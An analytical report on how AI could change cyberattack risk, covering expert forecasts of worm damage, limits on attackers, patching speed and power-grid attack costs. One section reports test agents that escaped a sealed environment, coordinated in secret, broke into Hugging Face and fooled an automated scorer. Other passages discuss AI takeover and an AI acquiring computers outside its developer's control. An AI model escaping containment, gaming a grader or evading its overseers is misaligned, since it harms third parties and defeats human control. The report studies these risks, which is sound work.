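With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). Each wave of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents, who estimated the danger from worms in 2026 under two assumptions. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the leading models enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time, to develop an elite exploit within three months. Respondents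 were to assume that anyone could download these models and that the models had no safeguards.

The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the second assumption. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model that multiplied the attackers' capability, their willingness and the potential damage. The estimated increase from this model was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major attack.

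How much damage a tripled probability adds depends on the starting probability. If the chance of a $10 billion attack rose from 5% to 15%, the expected damage would rise by at least $1 billion a year. If it rose from 1% to 3%, the increase could be as little as $200 million. The respondents seem to have started from a fairly high level. They must have expected several billion dollars of damage a year even without better AI, because damage could not otherwise reach tens of billions after rising no more than fivefold. The historical average is about $1 billion a year.

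The agreement among respondents calls for caution because the sample was small and everyone had read an earlier version of the report, so their answers were not independent of its arguments. They still disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. The results also assume that a model gives hackers this ability, so a company assessing a particular model would have to multiply the increase by the chance that it does.

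Individuals' willingness to attack matters a great deal because there are so many of them. Suppose ten state teams can build a destructive worm, and each has a 0.5% chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance of at least one release is about 5%. If AI gives the same ability to 1,000 individuals, each with a 0.02% chance of using it, the chance of at least one release by either group rises to about 22%. Individuals account for most of that risk, even though each is 25 times less likely to act than a state team.

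### Whether AI has reached the survey's threshold

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. At that time, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. The median expert thought AI would reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought it would do so in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

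When they published their report, they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

If such open-weight models trail by the four to six months that AISI estimates, they would have matched Mythos Preview's April 2026 performance between August and October. This inference from a general trend doesn't establish that any particular open model has reached the threshold, and neither would a high score on a hacking benchmark. The threshold concerns what moderately skilled people can achieve with a model in three months, so the best evidence would be a trial in which such people tried to do it.

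### What holds attackers back

Today's level of harm is a balance between attackers, who want more money or secrets, and everything that limits them, but in the equation, AI simply multiplies the number of attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on comments from a panel of practitioners, describes several of these limits.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how many more attacks criminals can carry out. Suppose a group spends six days breaking in, two negotiating and two laundering the money for each successful attack. If AI cuts the break-in to half a day, each attack takes four and a half days instead of ten. The group can then carry out about 2.2 times as many attacks, even though the break-in is 12 times as fast. If the people who launder its money can't handle any more, the number of attacks may not rise at all.

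Some barriers for criminals aren't technical. In SaferAI's workshop, experts pointed out that LockBit had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. A newcomer could use free ransomware instead, but victims may not take a threat from an unknown group seriously. The experts also doubted that AI could increase ransoms much, because many companies have a policy on whether to pay and criminals already base their demands on what the victim can afford.

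Attackers also run out of easy victims. According to one member of the Golden Gate Institute panel, when an easy new way into networks appears, ransomware groups all scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, attacks surge, and within a couple of weeks the groups run out of available victims. AI could make the surge faster without making it much larger.

More attempts also mean more chances of getting caught. If each employee who receives a fraudulent email has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 33% chance that somebody will report an attacker who sends 20 emails to a company. With 200 emails, the chance is 98%. An attacker can avoid this by sending 20 emails to each of ten companies, but not if the companies share warnings or use the same email provider.

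Fear of retaliation restrains both criminals and states. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Governments know that their own networks are vulnerable, and using a secret flaw may reveal it to defenders, who can then fix it. According to the panel, state hackers already have the technical ability to attack infrastructure cheaply, but a lack of intelligence about the target usually limits them. AI that only improved their technical skills would change little.

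These limits are weaker for some uses of AI than for others. An AI system that makes each attack more likely to succeed helps attackers without adding the activity that gets them noticed. A system that automates all the slow parts of an attack would help attackers far more than one that automates only the break-in. Golden Gate Institute also warns that AI could give advanced abilities to people with few resources who don't much fear the consequences, and that states may be less cautious during a war. This is why the worm scenario is more worrying than an increase in phishing emails.

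### How quickly defenders respond

When attacks increase, companies spend more on security, software makers fix more flaws and the police pay more attention. Defenders can also use many of the same AI tools as attackers. Better tools for finding flaws should help defenders most with new software, because developers can find and remove flaws before they release it.

Attackers can move faster than defenders when software is already in use. A company has to test an update before installing it everywhere, because a faulty one can shut down its business, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. An attacker can try an unreliable tool on a thousand companies and exploit those where it works. Golden Gate Institute therefore expects rapid change to favour attackers, at least until the pace slows, and points out that the fastest attackers can target the slowest defenders.

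Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI tools could fix software flaws but most organisations were not using them to do so. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber could develop fixes by November, but fewer than a fifth of the organisations in IBM's study used AI agents to manage software flaws. Writing a fix faster also helps only if people install it. In a 2023 report cited by Murray and colleagues, the NCSC and Britain's National Crime Agency said that 10% of devices may still lack an update four months after its release, while criminals usually have a working attack within a week.

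This matters for one of the policies that Halstead and Righetti asked about, in which a developer gives trusted defenders a new model four months before letting everyone download it. The median respondents expected this to reduce the danger from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. If a flaw affected 400 million machines, about as many as were vulnerable to WannaCry, and 10% still lacked the update after four months, 40 million would remain exposed, far more than the 230,000 or so that WannaCry infected. Even more would be exposed if we count the time defenders would need to find the flaw and write the fix, which would take up part of the four months.

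The other policy was to keep the model on the company's own servers, with safeguards against misuse. The median respondents expected this to help too, mainly against less skilled attackers, since the most capable ones could probably get around the safeguards. Estimates of how much either policy would help varied widely.

### When multiplication gives the wrong answer

Because attackers respond to profit and defenders respond to losses, a small change in one factor can cause a large change in another. Suppose an attempted attack costs a gang $1,000, has a 1% chance of success and brings in $80,000 if it works. The gang would earn an average of $800 per attempt, less than it spends, so it doesn't attack anyone. If AI raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the average rises to $1,200 and attacking becomes profitable. If only the chance of success changes in the equation, harm rises by 50%, which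 in this case leaves it at zero because the gang wasn't attacking anyone. In reality, the gang would start making as many attacks as it could manage.

An analyst who multiplies today's success rate by the uplift from AI could also overestimate the damage. If losses doubled, companies that had put off basic security measures might pay for them, and governments might step in. SaferAI's model includes neither effect, because it treats the factors as independent and keeps defences fixed.

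A model could link the factors, so that a more profitable attack attracts more attackers. But experts would have to estimate each link, and they have even less evidence about how criminals respond to profit than about how often attacks succeed. Bad estimates could make the total less accurate than it would be without the links.

A simpler alternative is to describe an AI system to experts in detail and ask how much damage it would do in a year. They can then allow for profit, new defences, government action and anything else they consider important. But one expert may imagine teenagers with a free model while another imagines a foreign army, and nobody can tell from their totals whether they disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently. Narrow questions make it easier to see where experts disagree and which part of an attack matters most. However, experts could agree on every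 narrow question and still reject the total if they thought the equation left out something that would change the total several times over.

The two methods work best together, and Halstead and Righetti used both. If the equation gave a 150% rise in harm but the same experts, asked directly, expected only 50%, an analyst could ask them what would hold the attackers back. They might name a limit missing from the equation, or they might turn out to be counting on defences that nobody has built yet.

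## Testing whether human attacks are a fair guide to AI catastrophe

Most of what experts know about cyberattacks comes from watching human attackers, who run short of money, time and skilled people and often fear arrest. Past attacks are a good guide to future ones if AI leaves those limits in place, but even a perfect record of past attacks could be misleading if AI removes some of them. Each of the three common arguments from existing harm rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about whether AI will remove these limits.

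### "AI adds little"

This argument needs three premises:

1. Attackers can already break into networks, steal data and disrupt services without AI.
2. Technical ability isn't what limits the damage they do.
3. AI helps defenders about as much as it helps attackers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. On misuse, they argue that a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for a customer from one meant for a fraud victim, so it is better to stop the fraud later, for example with email filters and web browsers. They also think automated tools for finding software flaws have so far helped defenders more than attackers.

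Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption should not be extended to criminals. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because errors have serious consequences and regulators are watching, but ransomware gangs face neither constraint. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about misuse is separate from their argument about jobs. The misuse argument rests on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They consider attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. But they also warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or face more extreme measures later. Their claim is therefore about what society could achieve with that investment, and it does not support the view that AI will add little risk whatever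 governments do.

The first premise is true of leading states, which can already attack infrastructure cheaply, but much less true of everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI could let individuals cause disruption that only governments could cause before. The lone attackers whom Anthropic caught in 2026 are early evidence for this, though at a far smaller scale.

The second premise holds fairly well for fraud and extortion but is weak for sabotage. A ransomware gang needs a victim who will pay and someone to launder the money, and AI supplies neither. An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't need to collect or launder money.

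The third depends largely on how quickly organisations install fixes, but cost matters too. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most capable AI is becoming expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford it for every system they own, while an attacker can pick a few. A typical run on AISI's hardest range cost $168. At that price, a company would pay $1.68 million to test 10,000 systems, and an attacker could try ten of them for $1,680.

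Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and haven't tried to attach probabilities to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI adds $10 billion a year to losses and a 10% chance that it adds $1 trillion. The median addition is $10 billion a year, but the expected addition is $109 billion. Both sides could therefore be right if one is describing the median and the other the expected loss.

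### "No catastrophe so far"

The second argument starts from the same record and draws a conclusion about disasters:

1. For decades, skilled attackers have had both the means and the motive to cause a catastrophe.
2. They haven't caused one.
3. Attackers with AI will run into the same obstacles.

Sean Lawson, who has studied three decades of predictions of cyber doom, thinks AI companies are repeating the kind of prediction that has failed before. In October 2026, Axios reported that the companies were rehearsing for the day after a major attack, which they expected within six to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news coverage treats such a scenario as evidence of the threat, as if serious people's worry showed that the worry was justified. He has a point, since a rehearsal provides no information about how likely an attack is. But past failed predictions don't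 provide much either, because 25 years without a $100 billion attack can rule out only quite high rates of such attacks.

The argument is much stronger if we can explain why attacks disappoint. Lennart Maschmeyer proposed an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), based on Russian operations against Ukraine. An attacker wants to act quickly, do a lot of damage and stay in control of the effects, but Maschmeyer argues that gaining one of these usually means losing some of the others. Hackers work inside systems that somebody else designed and runs, so they need time to learn how those systems behave. If they rush, they may do less damage than they hoped or cause effects they didn't intend. The more damage they attempt, the more likely someone is to discover them before they can do it.

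NotPetya spread fast and did enormous damage, but it also hit companies far from Ukraine. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, by contrast, was carefully prepared and hit its intended target. It left over 200,000 people without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

Tom Johansmeyer argues on economic grounds that cyberattacks do less lasting damage than natural disasters, because people can restore a computer far more quickly than they can rebuild a town. Even his figure for the MyDoom worm, $67 billion, is well below $100 billion, and it is probably much too high.

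The people with the means to cause a catastrophe have rarely wanted to. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, a state prepares to switch off a large part of the American grid in a future crisis. It wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making American retaliation certain. If real states reason this way, they chose how much damage to do in the largest attacks on record, and may have been capable of more.

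Maschmeyer's trade-off arises partly from limited labour. A human team can't study 50 other networks while it spends a year on one. If AI did the same work in a week, the attacker would still have to choose between speed and control, but could have more of both. An attacker who doesn't care where the damage spreads can give up control altogether. Even with AI, it would be hard to predict how an unfamiliar power station will respond, and reading other people's code doesn't fully replace trying the attack.

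Johansmeyer's point holds for data, since a company can restore wiped files from a backup, but it fails for some equipment and for deaths. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that large transformers can take years to replace, and patients have died during ransomware attacks on hospitals.

The record of human attacks is decent evidence about the attackers who carried them out. It supports the view that ordinary attacks will keep causing ordinary losses, perhaps more often. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that disruption will become a way of life, but their agreement is about how often disruption will happen. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență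 artificială au început deja* summarises a Financial Times article in which several specialists, including Lee, complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from the AI-assisted attacks already under way.

### "AI could do at least as much"

The third argument treats human damage as a minimum:

1. AI systems will be able to do whatever skilled human hackers can do.
2. Somebody will be able to run a great many copies of them.
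3. The copies, or the people directing them, will try to do harm.

Karnofsky makes the case on a much larger scale in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He considers the possibility that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, take power from humans entirely. He thinks human-like skills would be enough, without greater intelligence, if the systems sought to disempower humanity and had a population "in the same ballpark as (or larger than)" that of all humans. He reasons that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

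Prices from 2026 suggest how far away that is. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one copy nonstop for a year would cost about $96,000. The copy would work around 8,760 hours, nearly five times as many as a person with a full-time job, so the hours in one human working year would cost about $20,000.

| Copies running all year | Yearly cost at $11 an hour | Equivalent full-time workers |
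|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $96 million | About 4,900 |
| 1 million | $96 billion | About 4.9 million |
| 300 million | $29 trillion | About 1.5 billion |

The copies in the last row would cost roughly as much as the United States produces in a year. The first row is within reach of many governments and some criminal groups, and it would give them more skilled hackers than most countries have. These are the prices customers pay. The developer's own costs may be lower, and prices could fall a long way. Karnofsky's scenario therefore doesn't describe 2026, but an attacker doesn't need hundreds of millions of copies to outnumber every human team that has ever attacked a power company.

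The premise about intent needs the most support. A system that could cause $500 billion of damage a year might cause none, because its developer controls it or because it has no reason to. Existing losses aren't a minimum even for AI used by criminals, because most of them come from fraud, which depends on bank accounts, couriers and gullible victims as well as skill. It is reasonable to claim that AI "could do at least as much" damage, but estimating expected damage also requires estimating the chance that the ability gets used. Karnofsky argues from how skilled and numerous AI systems could be, not from cybercrime losses, so a low estimate of those losses doesn't refute him.

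### What AI would change about attackers

A shortage of skilled people shapes how attackers behave. Attackers often save a previously unknown flaw for an important target, since using it can reveal it to defenders. If AI made such flaws easy to find, attackers would have less reason to save them. According to a member of the Golden Gate Institute panel, many small countries can't match even today's cybercrime gangs, and AI could change that.

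Software also escapes some limits that apply to other weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, compare an AI agent with a robot weapon when both have escaped control. The robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while the agent needs neither and may be able to copy itself. They expect governments to build such agents anyway, and to use them before testing them fully, because threatening to cut off a rival's electricity and water is so useful. Small states that can't afford nuclear weapons may find this especially attractive. However, an agent still needs computing power, and the owner of that computing power can turn it off if they notice the agent in time.

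Attackers gain most from speed when they can finish before anyone responds. Seven former officials and security experts discussed this in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), which concludes that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by making existing methods faster and more widespread. This is plausible for stealing or wiping data, but less so for a long blackout, because the attacker has to keep the power off while engineers work to restore it. In 2015, Ukrainian operators restored power within hours by working switches by hand.

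Another difference comes from having many copies of the same thing. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Food spoiled, equipment broke and some shops reported fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports no confirmed evidence that the attackers used AI, and cautions that being able to take over a refrigerator controller doesn't mean being able to take over a power grid. But hundreds of shops had similar equipment with similar weaknesses, so the same attack worked on many of them.

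AI systems are identical copies, which affects the worst case more than the average. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of sabotaging their employer in a given year, and they decide independently. About ten will do it, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, and each year there is a 1% chance of a situation that leads every copy to sabotage the company. The average is still ten a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year all 1,000 do it at once. A company that saw only the first few quiet years would think the copies were safer than the staff. The similarity can also help defenders, since a method that detects one misbehaving copy should detect the others.

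Fear of punishment restrains only attackers who expect to be identified and care about the consequences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorists and other small groups may fear retaliation less than governments do. Such groups have seldom had the skill for a major cyberattack, so there are few examples of what they would do with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that AI could make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence of governments too.

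It can be hard to tell whether an attack has even happened. In little more than a week in November 2026, a Microsoft outage affected millions of users, a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded American flights for hours, and several banks had trouble with transactions. Officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, and blamed the grounding on problems during an upgrade of old equipment, according to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*. Many people still feared an attack. A government under that kind of pressure might retaliate against an innocent country or fail to punish the attacker.

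AI can also change the systems being attacked. In many essential services, people can now keep a hacked computer from causing physical harm by noticing strange readings and refusing odd instructions, and they restore service afterwards. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that putting AI into those jobs could remove this barrier and make recovery harder. The record of human attacks comes from a period when the barrier was in place.

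### What a $100 billion attack on the power grid would take

The American power grid is a good test of these ideas because people often mention it and someone has worked out the numbers. Van der Merwe estimated that causing $100 billion in damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid.

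We can check this against the 2015 attack in Ukraine. If 200,000 people lost power for six hours, the outage totaled 1.2 million person-hours. A week without power for 100 million people would total 16.8 billion person-hours, which is 14,000 times as much, because it would affect 500 times as many people for 28 times as long.

The estimate implies a cost of about $1,000 per person for the week, or $143 a day. A 2015 Lloyd's scenario, described by Fortune (2015), used a much higher cost. In it, an attack cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states for about four days and causes $243 billion in damage, or about $650 per person per day. Even at that rate, an attacker would have to cut off 38 million people for four days to cause $100 billion in damage, which is about 3,000 times the disruption in Ukraine and far more than any attack on record.

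The record has grown a little since 2015, but this has not changed. In July 2026 Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days, according to *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that calls it the most successful attack of its kind. The plant was minor and little damage followed. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that nobody had carried out a large-scale breach of the US grid by March 2026, although a senior energy official told him that the grid's growth gave attackers more targets.

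Van der Merwe looked at two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading failure and then keep the power from coming back. In both cases, the difficulty is combining many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets. AI could not remove that difficulty by solving a single technical problem, whereas the main obstacle for worms seems to be developing an elite exploit.

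Spare capacity can greatly improve an attacker's chance of disabling many sites at once. Suppose an attacker must disable 50 sites at about the same time and has a 90% chance of success at each. If the attacker prepares for exactly 50, the chance of disabling them all is about 0.5%. If the attacker prepares for 60 and needs any 50, the chance is about 97%. But if preparing each site takes five specialists six months, 60 sites take 150 person-years of skilled work, and few organisations could spare that many people. Both probabilities assume that the sites fail independently. If one operator notices something wrong and warns the others, the extra ten may not help.

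In the Lloyd's scenario, the attackers can fail even more often and still succeed. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, noted in 2017 that they needed to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, the United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids. An attacker therefore has many targets, but the separation makes it harder for one failure to spread across the country.

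AI agents that could do the specialists' work would loosen this limit. Even so, Van der Merwe advises companies against using a model's ability to enable a $100 billion grid attack as the trigger for expensive safeguards, for reasons that differ by attacker. A model able to guide unskilled people through coordinated attacks on a hundred sites would probably create more serious dangers in other fields, so a company would have grounds to act whatever it concluded about the grid. The most capable states may already be able to carry out the attack. They hold back outside a war mainly because they fear retaliation or escalation, and it is unclear how much a better model would change that.

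An attack that causes $10 billion in damage looks qualitatively easier, and van der Merwe thinks it may be a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person, it would leave 10 million people without power for a week, still about 1,400 times the disruption in Ukraine. More kinds of attacker could plausibly attempt it with some help, so a model that helped them would change the risk more clearly. The threshold is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that adopted it would have to act on attacks that its present policy doesn't describe as catastrophic.

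Some forecasts are far more severe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, potentially causing "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea far-fetched. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* compares AI that could attack critical infrastructure by itself with nuclear weapons. The power-grid estimates give some reason to doubt such forecasts, since they show how much has to go right for an attacker before damage reaches even $100 billion. But they don't settle the question, because they cover only one kind of target, and the attacks they describe are limited by coordination, which AI agents turned out to be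 rather good at in July 2026.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that 1,206 agents which should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They estimated that about 700 had joined the attack, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.

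At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that code from one of the models ran on 15 outside systems. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of American and Australian systems during the year, some of them belonging to governments.

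Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas in nearly all recorded human attacks someone expects to gain from the damage. The basic equation for cybercrime starts with the number of attackers, so it can't account for an attack without one. To estimate the risk of such accidents, an analyst would need to know how many times companies run capable agents and the chance that a run ends in a break-in. To use invented numbers, 10 million runs a year with a one-in-a-million chance each would produce ten break-ins. A billion runs would produce 1,000, even if no one's intentions had changed. Nobody outside the companies can replace these numbers with real ones.

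The threat of punishment doesn't work on such agents in the usual way either. Some of them recruited others to deliberately end their own runs to gather information for the group. The threat of prison or a counterattack won't deter a process that accepts being shut down to help with a task. These threats can still influence the company that runs the agents, which has money, a reputation and executives. To work here, deterrence has to influence the developer before an accident happens.

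The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems have hostile aims. AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes several sceptics. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the agents did what their training had rewarded, in a test environment with very poor security. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the episode negligence. The investigators' findings mostly support this reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents disguised what they were doing, but they were trying to win by fooling the automated program that scored the test, not to deceive people.

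This is only partly reassuring. The agents were after a good score, but they still compromised Hugging Face's systems. An agent pursuing a harmless goal can do as much damage to a hospital's network as one that intends harm. If the sceptics are right, though, the problem may be easier to fix, because companies know how to build better test environments and can stop rewarding the wrong behaviour.

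The companies had also set up these tests to measure hacking ability, so the agents were already attempting attacks when they reached the wrong targets. It would be much more surprising for an agent to do this during an ordinary task such as booking flights. The cases are also weak evidence of how much damage an accident could do. The agents coordinated in large numbers, but they didn't have to keep essential services switched off for a week while operators tried to restore them. The strongest lesson is that detection can be slow, since OpenAI took six days after the attack ended to find out about it, even with full access to its own agents' records.

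### Harm that a cyber baseline can't measure

Even a perfect forecast of AI's effect on cyberattacks would set no upper limit on the total harm from AI, because the total also includes every other kind of harm. Suppose AI adds $10 billion a year to cybercrime and also creates a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. That chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. American regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, so the expected loss from the pandemic is $100 billion a year, ten times the addition to cybercrime.

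Biological weapons lack the features that made past cyberattacks tolerable, since deaths can't be reversed the way data can be restored from a backup, and a pathogen has no kill switch. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. AISI has scored how feasible it would be to follow the laboratory instructions that AI systems write. The scores for work with bacteria passed a set threshold of five out of ten during 2025 and came close to nine in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. People who try to follow good instructions may still fail to make a weapon, but we can't use the record of ransomware to estimate how often they would succeed.

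The same article reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who estimated the chance of mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030 from several causes. They gave 21.5% for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons development together, and 18% for AI concentrating power in a few hands. The 21% figure doesn't separate hacking from weapons, so it can't be compared with any estimate of cyber damage. The causes also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

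Loss of control is even harder to measure on the same scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity and duration, from a system that briefly departs from its instructions to one that people can no longer stop. A yearly total of losses doesn't show whether the harm is permanent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on reducing risks from new technology, described one possible step to AP. An AI system trying to get around the rules could arrange to run on computers outside its developer's control. It might pay for them or take over machines without their owners noticing. Cybercrime accounts would record this as a few thousand dollars of stolen computing time, if they recorded it at all.
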